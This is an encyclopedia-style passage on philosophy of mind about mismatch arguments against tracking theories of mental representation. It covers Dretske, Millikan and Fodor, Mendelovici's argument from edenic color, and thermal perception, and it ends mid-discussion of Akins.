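# Mismatch arguments against tracking theories of mental representation

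## Content, tracking and how a theory of content makes predictions

In the philosophy of mind, mismatch arguments are objections to the tracking theory of mental representation, according to which a mental state represents whatever it reliably detects, carries information about or has the function of corresponding to. The objection is that some mental states, especially perceptual ones, seem to represent properties quite unlike anything they track. A person looking at a ripe tomato seems to see a simple red quality covering its skin, but the visual system responds to the proportions in which the skin reflects light of different wavelengths. If these properties really differ, tracking cannot be what makes the experience an experience of red. The philosopher Angela Mendelovici has developed this form of the argument in a series of works since 2010. The argument bears on the larger question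 of how anything in a physical world can be about anything else.

### Intentionality and content

A person who sees a blue cup has an experience of the cup, and one who thinks that grass is green has a thought about grass. Philosophers call this aboutness "intentionality", a term that has no special connection with doing things on purpose. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the term comes from medieval Scholastic philosophy and derives from a Latin verb meaning to be directed toward a goal or thing. Franz Brentano revived it toward the end of the nineteenth century.

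The content of a mental state is what the state represents. It need not correspond to anything that exists. Mendelovici and Bourget give the example, in *Naturalizing intentionality*, of the belief that Pegasus has wings, which is about Pegasus even though Pegasus does not exist.

A content is also distinct from the representation that carries it. The written sentence "grass is green" consists of ink marks, which are neither grass nor green, and a French sentence made of different marks has the same content. Many philosophers and cognitive scientists suppose that thought works similarly, so that thinking about horses involves an internal representation, perhaps a pattern of neural activity. By convention, they write the representation's name in capitals and its content in italics, so HORSE is the item in the head and *horse* is what it represents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's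 *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) distinguishes the question of why such items have any content at all from the question of why they have one content rather than another. Mismatch arguments mostly concern the second question.

The representation HORSE occurs in the mind of a child who wants a horse and in the mind of a driver who mistakes a roadside cow for one. Only the driver has made an error, because only the driver's state attributes a property to something. Mendelovici (2012), in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation*, calls states that do this attributive. They include perceptions and beliefs but not desires and hopes. An attributive state is accurate if the thing has the property and inaccurate if it lacks it, so accuracy depends on the state's content as well as on the world. For example, a belief that today is sunny is true on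 a cold bright day, but if the same internal state had the content that today is hot, it would be false on that day.

### Why philosophers wanted a naturalistic theory

Tracking theories became prominent in the 1980s and 1990s, and much of their appeal was the hope of fitting intentionality, or aboutness, into the natural sciences' picture of the world. Jerry Fodor argued in 1987 that if physicists ever complete their list of the basic properties of things, it may include spin, charm and charge, but it will not include aboutness. Anyone who thinks that intentionality is real must then suppose that it consists in something more basic. In Fodor's words, which Mendelovici and Bourget quote, "If aboutness is real, it must really be something else." A naturalistic theory of content is an attempt to identify that something else using only causes, probabilities, evolutionary histories and the like,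 without appealing to meaning or understanding.

This requirement excludes some familiar explanations of meaning. The sign "%" means percent, and a red octagon at a junction means stop, because people have arranged to use them that way. Thoughts cannot get their content from such arrangements, since making an arrangement already takes thought. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* therefore calls the content that these theories try to explain "underived", while other philosophers call it "original". Resemblance does not explain content either. Dennis Stampe, whose 1977 paper helped to start the modern debate, gave the example of a photograph of Judy, who has an identical twin, Trudy. The photograph looks equally like both twins, but it is of Judy because she played the right part in causing it.

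Nature contains many causal connections of this kind. Smoke in a forest is a sign of fire, and the rings in a stump are a sign of the tree's age, whether or not anyone is there to interpret them. In the 1970s, Hilary Putnam, Tyler Burge and Saul Kripke also persuaded many philosophers that words and concepts refer to things partly through causal connections with them. The idea that mental states represent things by tracking them was a small extension of these views.

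Tracking is a loose notion. A migratory bird may have an internal state that responds to the earth's magnetic field and so keeps the bird on course for Florida. As Mendelovici notes, the state tracks geomagnetic south in one way and Florida in another, and nobody supposes that a representation represents everything it tracks in one way or another. Tracking theorists agree that some tracking relation determines content but disagree about which one. They can also restrict the claim to simple representations. A representation of unicorns might get its content from simpler representations of horses and horns, each of which tracks something.

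Every theory of this type has the same form: a representation R represents whatever stands in relation T to R, where the theorist specifies T without using mental or semantic terms. One can test such a theory by choosing a representation, finding out what in fact stands in relation T to it, and comparing the content the theory therefore assigns with what people know about the content on other grounds. Mendelovici and Bourget mention two such grounds, introspection and folk psychology. Through introspection, people can notice what their own experiences and thoughts present to them. Folk psychology is the everyday practice of explaining what people do by their beliefs and desires. Both can go wrong, but they give people some idea of what HORSE represents before anyone has a theory of it.

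### The crude causal theory and the disjunction problem

The simplest choice for T is reliable causation. On this view, which Fodor named the crude causal theory, a representation represents whatever reliably causes it. Horses reliably cause HORSE, so HORSE represents horses. Nobody defends this theory, but its failure explains why all the others take the form they do.

Cows on a dark night can cause HORSE, just as horses do, so the crude theory wrongly assigns HORSE the content *horse or cow on a dark night*. If HORSE had that content, a driver who applied it to a cow on a dark night would not be making a mistake. The same happens with any other error, because whatever causes the mistaken application becomes part of the content. This is called the disjunction problem because the theory yields contents with an "or" in them. Someone might well have a concept with the content *mouse or rat*,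 but the crude theory cannot distinguish that concept from a concept of mice that its owner sometimes misapplies to rats.

A causal theorist also has to exclude causes other than look-alikes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a dose of LSD, a well-placed electrode or the question "What kind of animal is named 'Fido'?" might set off a representation of dogs, and that the pattern of light on the retina does so whenever a person sees a dog.

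The better theories all respond by holding that only some occurrences of a representation, or only some of its connections with the world, determine its content. The representation keeps that content on other occasions, when it may be mistaken. Mendelovici calls the circumstances in which occurrences determine content "content-endowing conditions". The main tracking theories differ in how they specify these conditions.

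### Dretske: indication and function

Fred Dretske started from the idea of information. Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, gives this definition: a signal r carries the information that s is F if and only if

P(s is F | r, k) = 1, while P(s is F | k) < 1,

where k stands for what the receiver already knows about the possibilities at the source. A gas gauge carries the information that there is gas in the tank if, given the reading, the probability that there is some gas left is 1. The connection has to be lawful. A thermometer carries information about the temperature of the room it is in, and none about a neighbor's room that happens to be equally warm, because it would have given the same reading had the neighbor's room been colder.

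Dretske had several reasons for setting the probability at 1, one of which concerns chains of signals. Suppose 0.9 were enough, and the probability of B given C and the probability of A given B were both 0.91. The probability of A given C could then be only about 0.83, in which case C would not carry the information that A, even though C carried the information that B and B carried the information that A.

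The definition rules out false information. If a signal carries the information that s is F, then s is F. A gauge stuck at "full" over an empty tank carries no information about the gas. Representations can be wrong, so carrying information, which Dretske later called indicating, cannot by itself be representing. The definition also refers to what the receiver knows, but a theory meant to explain content cannot rely on knowledge, which already has content. In later versions, Dretske replaced this reference with "channel conditions", the background circumstances in which the signal operates.

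To allow for error, Dretske at first identified the content of a belief with the information that an internal structure came to carry during a period of learning. After that period, the structure can occur without the corresponding fact, and the belief is then false. Fodor objected that this brings back the disjunction problem. If a cow had appeared on a dark night during the learning period, it would have caused the structure HORSE. The structure therefore never came to carry the information that a horse is present, only that a horse or a cow on a dark night is present.

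In the 1995 version of Dretske's later theory, as Bourget and Mendelovici describe it in *Tracking representationalism* (2013), a state represents the property F if and only if it has the function of indicating F. For example, the height of the mercury in a glass tube depends on both temperature and atmospheric pressure, and people could use the tube to measure either. The tube is a thermometer because its function is to indicate temperature. Organisms have no designer to give them functions, so Dretske appealed to evolution and learning. A heart pumps blood and also makes a noise, but natural selection favored hearts because they pump, so pumping is their function. Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander, who later built a tracking theory of her own, both defended this historical account of functions.

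Something can have a function without performing it. A damaged pineal gland still has the function of secreting melatonin even if it can no longer secrete any. Similarly, a state with the function of indicating horses can occur when there is no horse, in which case it misrepresents.

### Millikan: what the user of a representation needs

Millikan also appeals to evolutionary functions, but to those of the systems that use a representation. On her account, a producer generates a representation and one or more consumers respond to it. Producer and consumer may be two animals or two parts of one brain. Each consumer has a proper function, which is whatever its ancestors did that led natural selection to preserve them. It also has normal conditions, which are the circumstances in which those ancestors succeeded in doing it, whether or not they are usual. For a heart, the normal conditions include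 being part of an intact body and receiving oxygenated blood. With some simplification, *Why tracking theories should allow for clean cases of reliable misrepresentation* (Mendelovici, 2016) states the theory as the claim that R represents C if R's corresponding to C is a normal condition for R's consumers to perform their proper functions.

In Millikan's standard illustration, a beaver that senses danger slaps the water with its tail, and other beavers dive for cover. The splashing beaver is the producer and the others are the consumers. Diving helped the ancestors of today's beavers when there was danger at the place and time of the splash, and otherwise wasted their energy. A splash at place *l* and time *t* therefore represents that there is danger at *l* and *t*. A splash at a different place represents that there is danger at that place, so the theory gives a rule for a whole system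 of signals. The honeybee's dance has a richer rule of the same kind, which pairs the length and direction of the bee's run with the distance and direction of nectar.

On this account, the signal need not be right most of the time. Missing a predator harms a beaver much more than diving unnecessarily, so beavers might do well to splash at the slightest sign of danger, even if most of their alarms are false. The splash would still represent danger if it coincided with danger often enough for diving in response to benefit beavers overall. Under Dretske's definition of indication, by contrast, a splash indicates danger only if the circumstances leave no chance of a splash without danger.

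### Fodor: asymmetric dependence

Fodor wanted a solution that made no use of evolutionary history or of a special learning period. His proposal concerns the relations among the causes themselves. Horses cause HORSE, and so do cows on dark nights, but the second connection depends on the first. Two counterfactuals express the idea:

1. If horses did not cause HORSE, cows on dark nights would not cause it either.
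2. If cows on dark nights did not cause HORSE, horses would still cause it.

Fodor called this dependence asymmetric because it runs only one way. In general, R represents C if it is a law that Cs cause R and every other causal connection to R depends asymmetrically on the connection between C and R. Cows set off HORSE only because people mistake them for horses, so the content of HORSE is *horse*, and applying it to a cow is an error.

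Fodor added that the dependence has to hold at a single time. Without this restriction, the theory would wrongly imply that salivation in one of Pavlov's trained dogs means *food*, since the bell causes salivation only because food did so earlier. The restriction rules this out because the bell's effect depends on food only through the dog's past. Once the dog is trained, breaking the connection between food and salivation need not, at that moment, break the connection between the bell and salivation.

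### Optimal-functioning theories

In Michael Tye's version, a state's content depends on what the state would track under optimal conditions. According to his formula, which Bourget and Mendelovici quote from a 2000 book, a state S of a creature represents that P just in case, if optimal conditions obtained, S would occur in the creature if and only if P were the case, and would occur because P is the case. If a dark night is not an optimal condition for recognizing animals, then cows seen on dark nights don't count toward a state's content. Mendelovici understands optimal conditions, for theories of this type, as those in which the state helps or would help its present owner to survive or flourish. Millikan's theory differs mainly in that the relevant benefits are those that ancestors received, though Tye's own view also has some evolutionary elements.

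### One case and the content each theory assigns

The theories agree about HORSE, at least as their defenders intend them, but they can differ widely about simpler creatures, such as frogs. A frog shoots out its tongue at small, dark, moving objects. Let S be the state of its visual system that occurs when such an object passes and that triggers the tongue. In a pond, nearly all these objects are edible insects, but suppose S also occurs when someone flicks a lead pellet past the frog.

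| Theory | S represents whatever ... | Content of S | Is S in error when a pellet triggers it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crude causal theory | reliably causes S | *insect or pellet* | No |
| Dretske | S has the function of indicating | *insect*, if selection favored S for indicating insects | Yes |
| Millikan | has to be there for the tongue mechanism to feed the frog as it fed the frog's ancestors | *frog food* | Yes |
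| Fodor | causes S in such a way that all other causes of S depend on it one-sidedly | *small, dark, moving thing* | No |
| Optimal functioning | would cause S, with S occurring only then, in conditions good for the frog | *insect* | Yes |

Millikan's theory yields *frog food* because the tongue mechanism has the function of feeding the frog, and catching anything other than food would not have helped its ancestors. Responding to a fly with no nutritional value would be an error on her theory, even though the fly is an insect. The entry for Fodor follows from his two counterfactuals. If small, dark, moving things stopped triggering S, insects would stop too, because the frog's eye picks them out by their look. But if insects stopped triggering S, say because they had all turned white, small dark pellets would still trigger it. The connection between insects and S therefore depends on the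 connection between small, dark, moving things and S, but not vice versa.

The frog example cannot settle which of these theories is right, because nobody has independent knowledge of what the frog's visual state represents. People do have such knowledge of their own thoughts. They know that when they think about horses, they are not thinking about things that are either horses or cows on dark nights, and this was enough to refute the crude causal theory. The mismatch arguments rely mainly on conscious perception, which provides the same kind of test.

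### Phenomenal character

The phenomenal character of an experience is what it is like to have it, such as what it is like to taste sugar, feel a twinge of pain in the foot or see a clear blue sky. Some states with content have no phenomenal character. A person in dreamless sleep still believes that the sky is blue, but there is nothing it is like to have that belief at that time. Dretske, Tye and William Lycan hoped to explain phenomenal character in terms of content, and content in terms of tracking, and so to show how consciousness too fits into the physical world.

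Phenomenal intentionality theorists explain content in terms of consciousness, rather than the other way round. Stratman (2021), reviewing Mendelovici's 2018 book *The Phenomenal Basis of Intentionality*, quotes her claim that "all original intentionality arises from phenomenal consciousness". On this view, an experience with a bluish phenomenal character would represent blueness because of that character, whatever the experience tracked.

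## The argument from color, premise by premise

Mendelovici gave the mismatch argument in her doctoral dissertation, *Mental Representation and Closely Conflated Topics* (2010), and developed it in the third chapter of *The Phenomenal Basis of Intentionality*. Her main example is color. Let BLUE be the visual representation that occurs in a person to whom a cup looks a particular shade of blue. The argument then has three premises and a conclusion:

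1. If a tracking theory is true, BLUE represents what it tracks.
2. BLUE tracks a surface reflectance, a disposition to cause certain experiences in people, or the physical basis of one of these.
3. BLUE represents none of these properties. It represents something like edenic blue, a simple quality that seems to cover the surface of the cup.
4. Therefore, tracking theories make a false prediction about what BLUE represents.

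The objection to the crude causal theory had the same form, and tracking theorists answered it by excluding the circumstances in which people make mistakes. A similar response does not help with BLUE, because BLUE tracks one of the properties in premise 2 even in daylight and with healthy eyes. Tracking theorists can treat the representation of unicorns as a special case, but they cannot easily do the same for BLUE, because it does not seem to have simpler parts that could give it its content.

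Critics of the argument disagree about where it goes wrong. Those who think that the tracked property is the content reject premise 3. Some tracking theorists reject premise 2 and give a different account of what color vision tracks. Others hold that content depends on internal structure as well as tracking, which changes the prediction in premise 1. A critic can also accept all three premises but hold that "represents" has different meanings in premises 1 and 3, so the conclusion does not follow.

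### What color vision tracks

The reflectance of a surface is the proportion of incoming light it reflects at each wavelength. A full reflectance profile is a curve across the wavelengths people can see, from about 400 to 700 nanometers. The table gives three points on such a curve for an imaginary blue cup, along with the amount of light the cup would reflect, in arbitrary units, under white light and under a yellowish lamp.

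| Wavelength | Proportion reflected | White light: incoming → reflected | Yellowish lamp: incoming → reflected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 450 nm | 0.60 | 100 → 60 | 30 → 18 |
| 550 nm | 0.20 | 100 → 20 | 70 → 14 |
| 650 nm | 0.05 | 100 → 5 | 120 → 6 |

In white light, the cup reflects twelve times as much light at 450 nanometers as at 650, but under the lamp it reflects only three times as much. The proportions in the second column do not change with the lighting, and the cup would keep them even in the dark. A cup also looks much the same color by a sunny window as on a lamplit table, which suggests that the visual system responds to something about the surface and not just to the light that reaches the eye. As Mizrahi (2022) notes, philosophers who identify colors with reflectances take colors to be surface properties that do not depend on the lighting. Surfaces with somewhat different reflectance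 profiles can look the same shade, so BLUE probably tracks a range of profiles that look similar.

A reflectance is a disposition, because it concerns how much light the cup would reflect if light fell on it. The cup also has a disposition to cause experiences of a certain kind in people who look at it in ordinary light. Unlike the reflectance, this disposition involves viewers as well as the cup, and a species with different eyes might have different experiences of the same cup. Dispositions usually have a physical basis; for example, a glass's fragility depends on how its molecules bond. The basis of the cup's dispositions might be a pigment whose electrons absorb long wavelengths more readily than short ones.

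Mendelovici argues that BLUE represents none of the three candidates, so she does not need to decide which one it tracks, but a particular tracking theory does. In Neander's theory, roughly, a perceptual representation represents whatever the system that produces it has the function of responding to. The visual system responds to both the pattern on the retina and the surface of the cup, and in such cases Neander selects the item furthest back in the causal chain. As *Kolors Without Colors, Representation Without Intentionality* (Mendelovici and Bourget 2020) explains, the theory therefore predicts that color representations represent reflectances, which Neander calls "kolors". Neander accepts this prediction for perception but allows that color words and concepts may have other contents.

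### Edenic color

Mendelovici takes the notion of edenic color from the philosopher David Chalmers. In *Perception and the Fall from Eden*, he imagines a Garden of Eden where things have exactly the colors they appear to have. An apple in Eden is "gloriously, perfectly, and primitively red", and people there are directly aware of its redness. They lose this world by eating from two trees. They learn from the Tree of Illusion that a thing can look different at different times without having changed, and from the Tree of Science that a long causal chain of light, retina and brain connects an object with the experience of it.

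The story describes the property that things seem to have when they look colored, which Chalmers calls "perfect" color. Perfect color is intrinsic, meaning that whether a thing has it does not depend on anything outside the thing, so a world could contain perfect colors and no perceivers. It usually seems to cover a surface, though in smoke, flames and colored glass it seems to fill a volume. It does not consist in facts about light, molecules or experiences. Some perfect colors may have components, since a shade of orange might combine perfect redness and perfect yellowness in certain degrees, but the components would not consist in anything more basic.

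Chalmers thinks that a color experience has both an edenic content and an ordinary content. On his account, a reddish experience of an apple is perfectly accurate only if the apple has perfect redness. It is accurate by ordinary standards if the apple has whatever property normally causes such experiences, which in the actual world is probably a reflectance. The ordinary content derives from the edenic one, because the reflectance satisfies the ordinary content by playing the role that perfect redness plays in Eden.

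If Chalmers is right, premise 3 is too strong, since in one sense BLUE does represent a reflectance. But a weaker version of the argument would still hold, because a tracking theory that correctly identified the ordinary content would leave out the edenic content, which Chalmers considers more fundamental.

### Superficial character and deep nature

Philosophers disagree about what contents are, which might cast doubt on the claim that the content of BLUE is not a reflectance. Mendelovici responds by distinguishing a content's superficial character from its deep nature. Someone thinking that grass is green knows that she is thinking this and not that snow is white, but she may have no opinion about whether the content is a combination of grass and greenness, a set of possible worlds in which grass is green, or a property of her own mental state. These are rival accounts of the content's deep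 nature, or what it really is. She does know the content's superficial character, which Mendelovici defines, in a passage that Stratman quotes, as "the set of superficial features that characterize it" as the content it is.

Tracking theories are about deep nature, but they can still conflict with what people know about superficial character. Woodward observes in *Primer, proposal, and paradigm* that the two have no direct conceptual connection, but that rival theories of deep nature lead to different predictions about superficial character. If the content of HORSE is the property of being a horse, then a thought involving HORSE should seem to be about horses, and it does. If the content of BLUE is a reflectance, then there should be some sign of this in how a blue cup seems to the person who sees it, or in what her experience leads her to think and do.

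Premise 3 is most open to attack at this point. A content might have a deep nature that is not apparent from its superficial character, and philosophers who identify the blue quality with a reflectance think color is such a case. Mendelovici therefore has to show that the blue quality is not a reflectance, rather than only that people do not recognize it as one.

### The introspection test

Since Neander accepts that color representations represent reflectances, Mendelovici needs evidence that does not come from her own theory of content. Neander tests claims about content by whether they fit the best scientific explanations of an animal's capacities, and she requires perceptual representations to be normally causally sensitive to what they represent. Mendelovici and Bourget object that this causal requirement is already a loose statement of a causal theory. Philosophers who reject causal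 theories will reject it too, so it cannot settle the dispute. Mendelovici and Bourget propose two other tests, introspection and psychological role, which they think people can accept whatever theory of content they hold.

They use "introspection" to mean only a person's ability to tell what she is thinking about. She can tell that she is thinking about a white sandy beach, and not about the inside of a volcano or the state of the stock market, without having any insight into what thinking is.

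When this person looks at the blue cup, she notices a bluish quality on its surface. The reflectance profile in the table does not describe that quality, because it assigns a separate proportion to each wavelength, while the blueness seems to be a single thing. Chalmers makes a related point when he says that someone without color vision could know all about the physical properties of objects and still not know about their perfect colors. Such a person could learn every number in the cup's profile without learning how the cup looks. The complaint is that describing the content as a reflectance leaves out something people notice when they see colored things.

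The disposition to cause experiences is no better a match for the blueness we experience. It depends partly on how viewers would respond, but the blueness seems to belong to the cup alone. Bourget and Mendelovici describe an example of Gilbert Harman's in which Eloise looks at a tree and notices the green of its leaves and the brown of its trunk. These colors seem to her to be properties of the tree, not of her experience. Some philosophers think that, with effort, people can also notice qualities of their experiences. Even if they can, that would not make the green of the leaves look like a power to affect people.

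Nothing in how the cup looks concerns the physical basis of its color, such as pigments or electrons. A tracking theorist might offer a less specific description, such as "whatever property of the cup causes experiences like this one", but Chalmers rejects this as an account of how things look. An apple looks red, and its redness seems to be a definite quality in plain view rather than some unspecified property with the right effects.

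These observations carry some weight, but beaches and volcanoes are easy to tell apart, and telling whether a quality is identical to a reflectance requires finer discrimination. Adam Pautz, who also reviewed Mendelovici's book, agrees with her that tracking theories fail but suspects that defeating them requires arguments that are more empirical.

### The psychological-role test

A state's psychological role is what it does in a mind. Seeing a ripe tomato normally leads a person to believe that there is a red tomato in front of her, to think that she is seeing one if she considers the matter, and to treat it as a tomato, for example by slicing it for a salad. States often play the role that fits their content, though not always, so their roles give people some evidence of what they and others represent.

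If BLUE represented a reflectance, seeing the cup should make some information about its reflectance available for reasoning. Given the figures in the table, the viewer could conclude that the cup reflects more light at 450 nanometers than at 650, and that it would look nearly black under a lamp that gave off only long wavelengths. Nobody can work this out just from seeing a cup. A student of optics can, but only because she has a separate belief about how blue things reflect light. She would not need that belief if her experience presented the reflectance in a form she could reason with. Mendelovici and Bourget make the same point about a single shade they call "blue421". Someone who sees that a thing has this shade cannot infer from her experience that it has any of the properties the experience tracks.

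The same is true of the other two candidates. Seeing the cup leads to the belief that the cup is blue, not a belief about what experiences people would have if they looked at it. A small child who has never thought about experiences can still fetch the blue cup. People also used blue pigments for thousands of years before chemists discovered what makes them absorb some wavelengths and reflect others.

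The evidence from behavior is weaker. People match blue thread to blue cloth and look for a blue car in a parking lot. Mendelovici and Bourget hold that behavior toward colored things does not in general show that people represent them as having complex or dispositional properties. This seems correct, but most of this behavior would make sense if BLUE represented a reflectance, because someone who sorted cups by reflectance would usually put them in the same piles as someone who sorted them by edenic color. Behavior would favor one content over the other only if people did something that only one of them explained, and matching thread is not an example. The test of psychological role therefore depends mostly on what people can infer.

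Edenic blue fits both tests better. A person who represented the cup as having a simple quality on its surface would notice that quality and believe the cup had it, but could not infer anything from it about light or molecules. She would also expect the cup to keep its color when nobody was looking. Mendelovici and Bourget say only that color representations "arguably" behave as if they represented edenic colors, and the argument does not require this description to be exactly right. Tracking theories would be wrong in the same way if BLUE represented some other quality, as long as that quality differed from everything in premise 2. The similarities among colors provide a separate argument that it does.

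A tracking theory can pass these tests in other cases. When a person sees a round tomato, her visual system plausibly tracks its roundness. That property fits how the tomato looks, her inference that it may roll off the table, and the way she shapes her hand to pick it up. According to Pautz, Mendelovici concedes that people plausibly represent the shape of a tomato by tracking it. Her complaint about color is therefore not that tracked properties belong to physics, since shapes do too.

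### Whether anything has edenic colors

Many philosophers who think that color experience represents edenic colors also think that nothing has them, but the tests do not depend on this claim. They concern how the cup seems to people and what they infer and do when they see it, which could be the same whether or not the cup had edenic blue. Similarly, one can know that a belief is about a winged horse without knowing whether winged horses exist. In her 2012 paper, Mendelovici describes the view that there are no colors only as "a live possibility", and she refers readers to her dissertation for the case that some experiences do misrepresent the world.

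The argument assumes, in premise 2, that BLUE does not track edenic blue. This follows if nothing has edenic blue, because a state cannot track a property that nothing has. It might also be true if cups had edenic colors that made no difference to the light they reflect. But a philosopher who believed that cups have edenic colors, and that color vision detects them, could reject premise 2 and keep a tracking theory. Chalmers names John Campbell, Mark Johnston and Colin McGinn as philosophers who think that things have primitive colors. Defending premise 2 against this view requires scientific evidence about surfaces and the visual system.

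Chalmers doubts that anything has perfect colors. Illusions are a weak reason for this doubt, because they show only that people can have reddish experiences when no perfect redness is present. Other experiences could still be accurate. A stronger reason is that scientists have found no perfect colors in things and do not need them to explain color vision.

Chalmers's strongest reason comes from a thought experiment about two communities. The same apple normally causes reddish experiences in one and greenish experiences in the other, because of a difference in their eyes or brains. If both communities see the apple accurately, it is both perfectly red and perfectly green. One can imagine a further community for every other color, so the apple would have to have every perfect color at once, and no experience of its color could be wrong. If only one community is right, it would be arbitrary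 to pick either, because both visual systems work equally well and evolution would not favor one over the other. People would also have little reason to think that their own community was the one that was right. Chalmers concludes that neither experience is accurate and that the apple has no perfect color.

It follows that the edenic content of every color experience is inaccurate. Chalmers admits that this sounds wrong, because people ordinarily distinguish seeing a red wall from seeing a white wall that looks red under a red light. His ordinary standard of accuracy preserves the distinction, since only the red wall has the property that normally causes reddish experiences. Woodward does not find it overwhelmingly implausible that people represent redness even though nothing is red. Mendelovici and Bourget add that such errors can be useful as long as people make them consistently.

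### How people could represent colors that nothing has

If no cup has ever had edenic blue, it may seem mysterious that anyone could represent it. But people do represent some properties that nothing has. Chemists once thought that burning things gave off a substance called phlogiston, and they could represent things as containing it although nothing did. They may have been able to do this because containing phlogiston is a complex property, and they had come across simpler properties, such as being a substance and being released in burning. Edenic blue is supposed to be simple, so people could not have come to represent it by combining simpler properties.

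Chalmers sees no reason to accept that representing a simple property requires contact with instances of it. His example is a view derived from David Hume, on which people represent causation as a simple relation between events, although no such relation exists. This view may be false, but it seems coherent, and it would not be coherent if people had to encounter an instance of a simple property or relation in order to represent it.

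Contact with instances matters for some representations. A person's thoughts about water are about the liquid in the lakes and rivers around her. If a different liquid had filled them, someone just like her would have been thinking about that liquid instead. But a person can think about the property of being a philosopher without ever having met one, as long as she grasps what it would take to be one. Chalmers suggests that perfect redness is similar, because seeing a red thing gives people a grasp of what it would be for something to be perfectly red, even if that thing is not.

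A tracking theorist cannot reply that contact with instances is always necessary, because that is close to the claim in dispute in the argument from color. But they can fairly ask where the content of BLUE comes from if not from tracking, and Chalmers gives no detailed answer. He thinks that philosophers do not yet have a good theory of how mental states represent any properties at all, and that they understand representations that do not depend on the environment especially poorly.

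## Hotness, and how far the argument extends beyond color

If the argument rested on color alone, a tracking theorist could reply that color is a special case. Mendelovici and Bourget mention other possible mismatches, including the perception of hotness and coldness and the representation of moral properties. Hotness is the closest of these to color. A person who picks up a hot mug seems to feel a simple quality in the mug, much as she seems to see a simple blue on a cup. Let HOT be the representation she has when she feels this quality, and let COLD be the one she has when she picks up a glass of ice water. If both track properties unlike the qualities she feels, tracking theories make a false prediction about them too.

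### What thermal experience might track

HOT and COLD might track the temperature of the object or the mean kinetic energy of its molecules. Many philosophers think these are one property under two descriptions. A third candidate is the temperature of the person's skin, which rises when she holds a hot mug. The fourth is heat flow, the rate at which energy enters or leaves her skin because of a temperature difference.

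The candidates come apart when a person touches different materials in the same room. If two thick bodies at different temperatures touch, the surface where they meet settles almost at once at a temperature between the two:

Tc = (b1T1 + b2T2) / (b1 + b2)

Here T1 and T2 are the starting temperatures of the two bodies, and b1 and b2 are their thermal effusivities. A material with a high effusivity exchanges heat readily with whatever it touches. Gray (2023), in *Thermal Perception and Its Relation to Touch*, calls effusivity the "contact coefficient" and gives it as the square root of the product of thermal conductivity and heat capacity (the formula needs heat capacity per unit of volume).

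Suppose a person whose skin is at 33 °C touches a block of wood and a block of steel, both at 18 °C. In SI units, b is roughly 1,500 for skin, 400 for wood and 14,000 for steel. For wood, Tc is (1,500 × 33 + 400 × 18) / 1,900, or about 30 °C. For steel, it is (1,500 × 33 + 14,000 × 18) / 15,500, or about 19.5 °C. In this model, heat flow out of the skin is proportional to how much the skin's surface cools.

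| Candidate | Wood | Steel |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature of the object | 18 °C | 18 °C |
| Mean kinetic energy of its molecules | same as steel | same as wood |
| Temperature of the skin's surface | about 30 °C | about 19.5 °C |
| Heat flow out of the skin | 1 unit | about 4 units |

The formula assumes perfect contact and ignores the blood that warms the skin, so it overestimates how much a real hand cools. *Thermal touch* (Jones, 2009) reports that ten seconds of contact with copper at room temperature can lower skin temperature by as much as 5 °C, while plastic lowers it by less than 2 °C. The metal also feels colder than the plastic, though both are at the same temperature.

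By the formula, the wood would have to be at about −31 °C to cool the surface of the skin as much as the steel does at 18 °C. If both blocks were at 48 °C, the contact temperature would be about 36 °C for wood and 46.5 °C for steel, and the steel would feel hotter. One therefore cannot correct for the material by assuming that steel always feels colder than it is.

A tracking theorist therefore faces a dilemma. If COLD represents a low object temperature, people get temperatures wrong whenever they touch wood and steel in the same cool room. This happens with healthy skin in ordinary conditions, so the theorist cannot dismiss it as an error caused by poor conditions, like misidentifying a cow on a dark night. If COLD represents heat flow, the experience is accurate, because heat leaves the hand faster when it touches steel. But heat flow is a relation between the object and the hand, and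 the coldness seems to belong to the steel alone. If COLD represents skin temperature, the experience is also accurate, but a similar difficulty arises because the steel seems cold, not only the hand.

Frequent error does not by itself rule out the view that feelings of hot and cold represent object temperature. A beaver's splash can represent danger even if most splashes are false alarms, and COLD could represent low temperatures even if people often misjudge them. A better reason for doubt is that temperature does not match the felt quality. Gray observes that temperature is a single scale from low to high, while hotness and coldness feel like two qualities, each ranging from faint to intense. People also did not learn that heat involves molecular motion by touching hot objects.

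Van Westen (2023) defends temperature as the content of thermal experience in a doctoral thesis, *The Philosophy of Temperature Perception*, and questions Gray's observation because cold things also feel less warm than warm things, so a person can arrange all her thermal experiences in one order. Even if hot and cold feel like two qualities, an animal might represent a single quantity in two ways because it needs to respond differently to overheating and to chilling. This reasonably explains why there are two feelings, but it does not show that either feeling presents a position on a scale of temperature.

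### How the skin responds to temperature

Several kinds of nerve endings in the skin respond to temperature. Jones reports that cold receptors fire most vigorously when the skin is at about 25 °C and warm receptors when it is at about 45 °C. Between 30 and 36 °C, the normal range for skin, both kinds fire spontaneously, but people usually feel neither warm nor cold. Other nerve endings respond to harmful heat and cold and cause pain.

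These nerve endings contain proteins called TRP channels, which open at particular temperatures and cause the nerve to fire. Some chemicals open them too. Capsaicin, the hot ingredient in chili peppers, opens a channel that also opens in painful heat, and menthol opens one that also opens in the cool. The nerve then sends the brain much the same signals as it would if the temperature had changed, so a chili burns even in a cold salad and mint feels cool at body temperature.

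As van Westen notes, menthol does not have an inherently low temperature and causes no special exchange of heat. The cool feeling it produces is therefore an error whether COLD represents temperature or heat flow. Such errors give the mismatch argument little support, because a tracking theorist can exclude menthol from the conditions that determine content. Touching steel is harder to exclude, because people constantly touch things that differ in how well they conduct heat.

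### Akins: the thermal senses are not thermometers

Ernst Heinrich Weber distinguished the skin from a thermometer as early as 1846, according to Christensen's *Making Sense of Temperature in Early Psychophysics* (2014). He held that a thermometer registers the heat of its mercury at a given moment, while the body registers changes from a "zero point", the temperature of the body or skin.

In *Of sensory systems and the “aboutness” of mental states*, Kathleen Akins (1996) uses thermal perception to argue against the view that the senses describe objective features of the world. She criticizes philosophers who try to explain mental content naturalistically for assuming this view. On the traditional view, as she understands it, a signal is informative only if it occurs when and only when a particular stimulus is present. Van Westen gives several reasons why thermal receptors do not meet this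 standard.

First, different temperatures can produce the same signal. The firing rate of cold receptors rises as the skin cools to about 25 °C and falls as it cools further, so they fire at the same rate at 21 °C as at 29 °C. The brain might resolve this ambiguity by combining signals from cold and warm receptors, but the proportions of the two vary across the body, and Akins sees no reason to think that the brain has a record of them. According to Jones, the forearm has about seven cold-sensitive spots per 100 square millimeters but only about 0.24 warm-sensitive ones.

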